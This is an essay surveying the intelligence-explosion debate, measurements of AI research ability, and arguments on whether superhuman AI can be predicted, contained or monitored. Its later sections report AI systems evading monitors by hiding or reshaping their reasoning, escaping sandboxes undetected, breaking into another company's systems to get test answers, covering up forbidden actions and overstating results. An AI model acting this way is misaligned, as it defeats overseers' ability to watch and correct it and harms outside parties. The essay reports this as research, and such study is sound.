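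So far, events look more like Hanson's picture. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people, sell their models to the public and learn from one another's work. But Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's enormous database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Hanson had defended it, while Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon. The systems that succeeded learned from data instead. Neither outcome shows what will happen when AI can do all of its own research, because no company has reached that point.

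### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, put the case for an intelligence explosion into explicit steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

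Chalmers allowed more time than most believers did. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. He also made each step conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought a choice by people or machines not to continue was a more likely obstacle than any limit on intelligence.

The last step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and after 50 generations the latest machine is 117 times as intelligent as its human inventors. Good's argument lacked this premise, and by stating it Chalmers made it easy for critics to identify and challenge.

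His argument still allows a very slow explosion, because it does not specify how long each generation takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that these times affect whether capability can reach infinity by a particular date. It can if each generation takes half as long as the last, like the doublings in the growth model with p = 2. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so capability never reaches infinity by any date, however much each machine improves on the one before.

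In practice, the time between generations cannot keep shrinking forever. Engineers may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes it as plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

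In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what evidence there was about the returns when a mind works on making better minds. He pointed to human evolution again. The human brain is about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and this fairly modest increase in size came with an enormous increase in ability. He inferred that returns to brainpower had not collapsed on the way to the human level. This is some evidence against a ceiling just above human intelligence, but weak evidence for runaway self-improvement, because evolution produced the better brains, and it did not become more effective as they improved.

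Yudkowsky often compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, which was enough for the reaction to double every two minutes. The comparison also shows why generation time matters. The doubling took two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged seconds late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled in about a second, too fast for anyone to push a control rod back in.

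### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His strongest evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If each improvement to AI is also harder to find than the last, a smarter AI may not progress any faster than its predecessor.

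Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI did 90 per cent of the work in a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast, however clever the AI became. Chip factories take years to build, and experiments take time to run. He adds that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance, so even runaway improvement in hardware might produce unspectacular growth in intelligence.

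The argument that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker than it looks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work people can do grows faster still. In Bloom's figures, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort yielded nearly five doublings in transistors. AI systems that do research might also double their own numbers by making AI software twice as efficient, which human engineers could not do by improving a chip.

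Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, and how much they limit progress depends on how much human work AI research still needs. If 10 per cent of the work requires people, research can speed up at most tenfold. But AI developers will try to automate whatever is holding them up, so that share may keep shrinking. Even a tenfold speed-up would be disruptive.

The objection from chess depends on how one measures skill. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress looks steady in Elo points and exponential in odds. This answers Thorstad's example, but it undermines the claim that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as people, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

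Chalmers had tried to avoid relying on a general scale of intelligence. His argument requires only some ability that helps a machine build successors with more of it, and that correlates with other abilities people care about. This approach is sensible, but somebody still has to find such an ability and measure it. Researchers have since concentrated on the efficiency of AI software, which is fairly easy to measure.

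### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and its AI can do the work of its researchers. If the company makes the software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort that has gone into it doubles. The Oxford research group Forethought and others call this number r.

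If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but there are also twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes the same time, and growth is exponential, which corresponds to p = 1 in the growth model. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the extra researchers are not enough to offset the difficulty, and progress slows.

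| r | Research for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 510 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | Just over 3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | About 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The table assumes that r stays constant and that researchers never duplicate one another's work, so the real times would probably be longer. It also includes only the effect of adding researchers, not of each one getting smarter.

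Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts r at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and companies' efforts to improve it had both been roughly tripling every year. But the paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If effort triples each year, those figures imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. According to the table, the wait would be centuries at the lowest value and less than two years at the highest.

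More precise measurements of the past would help but would not settle the matter, because researchers will presumably use up the easier improvements at some point, and r will then fall. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends on how returns behave over the entire course of growth, so measurements over a few years cannot confirm it or rule it out.

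### When chips are scarce

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its research computing on experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest on the final training of the models it released. Hiring more researchers does not help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

For illustration, suppose research effort depends 40 per cent on researchers and 60 per cent on experiments, and that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only about 32 per cent, and r has to exceed 2.5 before progress speeds up. If extra researchers cannot make up for missing chips at all, software research stops accelerating as soon as chips run short. One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing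 power each experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back towards 1. That holds if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but not if each new generation of models needs larger experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, the question that matters most here, but their data did not settle it. One version of their analysis suggested that researchers substitute for it easily. The other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, suggested that they hardly substitute for it at all.

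Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each improvement in AI helps to make the next one. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can continue without more chips or staff only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort for each point.

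They then compared this with what companies had reported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model the company had released in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported from using AI rose from little or nothing to fourfold. That is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold increase. The staff had probably also overestimated the benefit.

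If the model is roughly right, self-improvement was therefore probably not yet running away in mid-2026. But the benefit of each point had been rising. Moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did not speed up anyone's research much, but GPT-5 was far more useful to researchers than GPT-4. If that continues, the figure could pass 15 per cent in a few years or sooner, and researchers might be slow to notice because their best evidence is people's impressions of their own productivity.

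### Experiments on AI as a researcher

Several groups have tried to measure how well AI does research without relying on such impressions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, using eight tasks typical of AI development, such as selecting text to train a small language model. The AI being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI wrote the code, and it was the same one in every run, so that differences in programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip.

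They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding AI and the same limits. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach a given score. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it lies above 1, the level of human performance. A run by the AI cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human.

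The efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they matched a human solution, doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This acceleration strongly supports Yudkowsky's side, but it rests on less than a year of models. The quality of the models' best solutions, measured against the experts' results, did not accelerate and doubled about every 15 months throughout.

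Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas in 540 of the AI's final submissions and found none with a major component missing from the published literature. Most submissions combined known methods in new ways or carefully adjusted existing ones. The experts did not invent anything either, which is unsurprising with 40 hours of computing. The test therefore shows that AI can beat good researchers at ordinary experimental work, but not whether it can do the rarer work of inventing a new method.

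The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the human method, so the test no longer required them to invent it.

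In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each question came with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

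The AI did all the engineering, which surprised most of the dozen collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. But it tested its most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them within ten hours. One reviewer complained of "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to the conclusion that nothing of the kind could work. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the AI added caveats instead of changing its approach. It finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

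These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a tiny sample. But a second AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when it tried one of the questions, and the reviewers complained about basic mistakes that another reader could check.

### How all these results can be true

The results conflict only if research is a single skill. In TasteVal, the AI got a reliable score after every experiment and could keep what worked. The AI in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score and had to decide for itself what would count as an answer, and whether a failed experiment meant the idea was bad or the test was too small.

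Jaffe and Sherburn's own results support this explanation. They repeated four of their tasks without showing the AI how they would score its work. One model's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though with only four tasks this might be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the AI because the experts had not faced the harder version.

Even a reliable score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a weak AI model had to teach a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the stronger model's potential in seven days, and nine copies of Claude reached 97 per cent in five more days. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its own commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The method worked very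 well on the small models in the experiment, but a company that wants AI to improve its next large model needs methods that work at that size.

AI agents' papers also differ from human ones in novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 AI agents that each led a study over 12 weeks, with people choosing only the broad themes. The agents' papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent of them introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. Agents are easy to copy, so enough of them could still produce many new ideas at that rate, though somebody would have to pick out the good ones.

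The models also differed in age. Opus 4.8, whose papers the reviewers rejected, was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts in TasteVal, and a newer model might have written better papers. The companies' own reports also show rapid but uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

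Thorstad's point about bottlenecks fits this pattern. AI has taken over a growing share of the coding and experiments, while people still choose most of the questions and judge the answers. As long as they do, their work limits the speed of the whole process. But the experiments also show that this limit is moving. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, though most of the collaborators who watched it had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

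### Forecasts that still differ

Jaffe and Sherburn applied their result to two existing models of AI progress. One, the AI Futures Model, simulates how AI might automate its own development. In this model, better choice of experiments alone can make progress self-reinforcing. Adding the TasteVal trend raised the chance of this from 51 to 88 per cent and moved the middle estimate for the arrival of AI that is superhuman in every field from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn called these extrapolations naive because they assume that what holds for eight small tasks also holds for the largest models.

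The effect on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is less clear. In TasteVal, the efficiency of experiments doubles with every 4.6 points on the capabilities index, almost exactly the rate the loop needs. But this applies only to experiments that AI directs. If AI runs the whole laboratory, the loop sustains itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider reasonable. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget. The result therefore depends heavily on whether companies can do without their human researchers, which the other experiments call into question.

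In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

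Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation was 2040. The two men disagree less than the dates suggest, since AI could match the best experts before it can automate all work. For example, it may master physics years before robots learn plumbing. A 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is also high for a sceptic. In August 2025, experts had given the same chance, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, to a much milder event, a tripling of the rate of AI progress by 2029.

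Patel's argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, even though its tests are slower and cost far more. If he is right, AI should soon do well at tasks that are slow or expensive to score, or that have no score at all. It would be good evidence if a new model won acceptance from the original authors in a repeat of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, or if one invented a training method as good as the human one in Epoch AI's test without having seen the human method. Another record in mathematics would add little evidence, because nearly everyone now expects more of them.

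Erdil has argued elsewhere that a shortage of good training data holds AI back. On that view, AI will keep improving fastest at tasks where computers can generate and check their own examples, and progress on other tasks will take many years of collecting data and building chips. His view would be more plausible if models that excel at every scored task kept failing at open-ended research, and less plausible if AI began to learn unfamiliar kinds of work from a few examples, as people do.

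An earlier test may come from OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company already has what it calls an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If it meets its goal and its models then improve much faster on the same number of chips, Patel's forecast will look cautious. If it meets the goal and progress hardly changes, the most likely explanation will be that a shortage of chips is limiting the automated researchers, and Erdil's later date will look much more plausible.

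## Whether AI that outdoes people can be understood and controlled, 2015 to 2026

AI could become impossible to foresee or control through steady improvement alone, without runaway self-improvement. Vinge had supported the claims that superhuman AI cannot be foreseen or controlled mostly with analogies, such as a dog that thinks for a thousand years and gains no human insight. From about 2015, some computer scientists looked for proofs.

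Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville gave the shortest argument that people cannot predict a superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. He concluded that nobody can predict them, because by definition nobody is that smart.

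The argument leaves out ways of predicting that take no intelligence. Someone who starts two identical chess programs from the same position, and lets one run slightly ahead, can predict every move of the other without being good at chess. People can also predict some of a superintelligence's decisions without being geniuses. If its goal is to pass an arithmetic test, it will write 4 for two plus two.

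Yampolskiy claimed less than Vinge did in his strongest statements. He accepted that people can predict such an AI better than by random guessing, and that some subgoals, like Omohundro's drives, serve almost any goal. He ruled out only exact and consistent prediction of each action, a limit Yudkowsky had already accepted in the example of playing chess against Kasparov.

Safety often does not require predicting exactly what a system will do. Yampolskiy pointed out that the developers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did not know its next move. But they could be confident the move would be legal, because they had programmed it with the rules.

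Limits like this are harder to set outside chess, because an AI might do something nobody had thought of. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. One is that chemists know enough about atoms to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have defended themselves against people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. How well people can limit an AI's options therefore depends on how well they understand the field it acts in, and they understand chemistry much better than human behavior.

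Yampolskiy concluded that 100 per cent safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer. No engineer can promise a 100 per cent safe bridge either, so this conclusion is little help in judging how dangerous AI will be.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that nobody can have complete control of an AI. One of his arguments is a paradox in which somebody orders an AI to disobey, so that it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. But soldiers are under an officer's command even though the officer could give an order that nobody can follow. He also cited what he took to be the general view among researchers, that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined forever. Chalmers had made a better point about confinement, that a box from which no information escapes would be "pointless". People build an AI to get answers from it, and every answer is a way for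 it to affect the world.

### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) offered a more technical proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of finding one method that can take any program and any input and work out, in a finite time, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

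Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow. Reasoning out the answer can also be very hard. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a method that solved the halting problem would also settle the conjecture.

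Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a method existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer is "stops". The method would therefore be wrong about this program.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

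1. Suppose a checker can examine any program and its input, and always determine correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. While T runs in isolation, it cannot hurt anybody.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, the harmful part never starts.
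5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether T stops.
6. T and I could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no such checker.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) defined containment as a strategy that stops an AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a program that can check whether any given AI will cause harm. The paper argued that no such program can exist and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

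The proof is correct, but it depends on nothing specific to harm or superintelligence. If the new program prints the word "banana" instead of hurting anyone, the same steps prove that no checker can work out, for every program, whether it will print "banana". Programmers still write programs every day that they know will never print it. The theorem also applies to collections of quite simple programs. Yampolskiy, who shares the pessimism about containment, noted in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

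A checker can be useful without being right about every program. It could block every program that it cannot prove harmless. It would then block some harmless programs, so it would not meet the definition of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues used, but it would not let a harmful one through.

One of their examples shows how much people can learn about particular programs. They discussed very simple imaginary computers that read and write marks on an endless tape, and asked how much such a machine can do before it stops. For machines with five internal states, the record was 47,176,870 steps. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer than the record. The group had no method that works for every machine, so it used several that each worked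 for many machines and wrote separate proofs for a few difficult ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that mathematicians can prove things about particular programs, but they thought this was possible only for very restricted ones, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. They also admitted that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, and are rightly confident that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. Their doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence is reasonable, but the halting problem adds little support for it.

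### Software that comes with a proof

Proofs about software used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, for instance to open a compressed file.

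Programmers usually test such code by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Claude turned existing tests of this kind into mathematical statements and then wrote proofs that the code would not fail. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to rely on Claude's own claim that it was correct. Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

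The proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls a library, and they hold for any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. But the guarantee assumes a particular kind of processor and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. It also covers only crashes and similar failures, so the code could still give wrong answers.

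Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents and engineers at Google DeepMind proved that the finished encryption code of Signal, a private messaging app, meets its specification. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines to check the code instruction by instruction.

These projects are good evidence that the halting problem does not rule out proofs of safety, but they do not show how to prove that an AI model is safe. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that a proof requires somebody to first define how the software should behave, and that even then designers cannot anticipate everything that goes wrong once people start using it. "Does not write outside its own memory" is easy to define, but nobody has a definition of "does not harm people" that covers medical advice, share trading and jokes.

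A neural network is also much harder to analyze part by part. A programmer who writes code to open compressed files gives each part a job, so the parts can be proved correct one by one. Nobody assigns jobs to the billions of numbers in a large AI model, because training sets them automatically. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes such models as "grown, not built". Engineers could prove that the software running a model never crashes, but the model might still recommend a lethal dose. Researchers have proved some narrow facts about small networks, for example that no slight change to a certain picture will alter the label a network gives it.

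Proofs could still help people control an AI from the outside. Engineers could verify the software that determines which files and networks an AI can reach, much as a bank can put a time lock on its vault even though it cannot prove how its clerks will behave. Verification would not protect people who give the AI more access themselves, as the masters in Vinge's story free their prisoner by taking the prisoner's advice.

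### A discovery that people could follow

AI has now found things that experts had spent decades looking for, so whether people can understand what a cleverer mind discovers is no longer a purely hypothetical question. One of the clearest cases began with 3SUM, the simple puzzle of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −9, 2, 5, 7, 11 has such a triple, because 2 + 7 − 9 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many steps. A related puzzle is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, for which the textbook method takes about n³ steps with n places.

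Over decades, researchers had found only slight improvements, which left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many came to assume that nobody could do better and built a theory on this assumption. They showed that a much faster method for any of a long list of other problems would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest routes, so if those two could not be improved, neither could the others.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that the assumption was false, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Researchers had believed that any improvement of this kind was impossible. The result has no practical use yet. Even if the new method took exactly n^1.9992 steps, it would save only about 1 per cent of the work on a million numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the method to halve the work.

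Claude discovered the algorithm. Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and found further consequences. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The method depends on multiplying two tables of numbers. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both puzzles into the problem of multiplying a tall, narrow table, with N rows and D columns, by a short, wide one, with D rows and N columns. The product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Each entry takes about D multiplications, so computing the needed ones separately takes about N²√D steps. In 1982, Don Coppersmith had published a way to compute the whole table in little more than N² steps, but most of those steps go toward entries that aren't needed. The new algorithm follows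 Coppersmith's method but skips the operations used only for those entries, which reduces the total to about N²/D^0.063 steps.

Skipping operations does not save enough with most fast methods of multiplying tables. It works here because Coppersmith had used a formula by Arnold Schönhage that has an unusually convenient pattern. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, although the formula that worked had been in print for more than 40 years.

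This supports Hall's claim that people can learn what machines discover. Alman and Vassilevska Williams confirmed the algorithm and improved it, which would have been very hard without understanding it. The older theory was also useful. Researchers had linked all those problems to explain why none of them could be solved faster, and the same links now gave faster algorithms for many of them at once.

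The case is much weaker evidence against the claim that people cannot foresee what superhuman AI will do. Experts had considered the problem at the centre of the new method one of the most reliably hard in the field, so they had expected the opposite of what Claude found. They could, however, follow the discovery afterwards.

3SUM was also a favourable case, because the answer used ingredients experts already knew and fitted into an ordinary paper. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced the next month, is far too long for anyone to check by reading. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alex Kontorovich, who heads the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims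 to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he does not yet understand it.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude, said he was presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Their work had produced more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may well find a shorter version, as they often have with long proofs. But if AI produces such results faster than people can understand them, people will know that more and more results are true without knowing why.

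A proof that nobody understands is still safe to accept, because a checker can verify every step, whoever wrote it and whatever their motives. Advice about the world can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI recommends a new pension system. The results will take 30 years to appear, and the country cannot try two systems on the same people to compare them. If ministers cannot follow the reasoning, they have to trust both the AI's judgement and its motives. For advice like this, it would help a great deal to see what the AI is thinking.

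### Reading what a model is thinking

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from the activity inside it. One of their simplest tools is a probe, which Astral Codex Ten explains with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher runs the network on many different texts about cats and finds that the average activity of the neurons is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. For a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by its average and adds up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 gives a score of 0.70, so the text probably has something to do with cats, while activity of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 gives only 0.08.

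A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, and many researchers wanted a complete account of how a model works. They first hoped each neuron would stand for one idea, but this turned out to be false. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one in a very simple model that seemed to represent God. By 2025 much of this work had proved unreliable. Different teams got different results from the same model, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

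Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Lewis Smith and seven colleagues published in December 2025, describes a move to practical problems on which they could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

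Some of Lindsey's reasons for the change were alarming. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been thinking. The easiest way to find out had been to read the reasoning that models write before they act, but models were starting to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model monitor another's reasoning and actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

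The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

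Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI and several universities tested this by asking models to solve problems while following rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports that 13 models from several developers succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time with reasoning of moderate length, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The test measures whether a model can change its reasoning when told to, not how often it hides anything in ordinary use.

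In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but had no access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

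According to 凤凰网, the institute saw no sign that these trends would reverse on their own. Competition could make them worse. TNW (2026) writes that some reports suggested OpenAI had deliberately limited how much of Astra's output people could see, to make it more capable. The company has not confirmed this, but if the method worked, rivals would have a reason to copy it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and blamed confused reporting for encouraging one.

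Vinge expected people to lose track of AI because its thoughts would be beyond them. So far, people have struggled to follow Astra because it does not show its work. A clever teenager could solve the same problems and explain the solutions on paper, so AI can become hard to follow long before it is superhuman.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitoring raised about half as many serious warnings about Astra as about the model before it. The drop is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety when the model is also harder to read, because the monitoring may be missing problems.

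### Control in practice

In late July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Omohundro's drives fit this case better than they fit the cryptocurrency mining, because the answers would have helped the models with their task.

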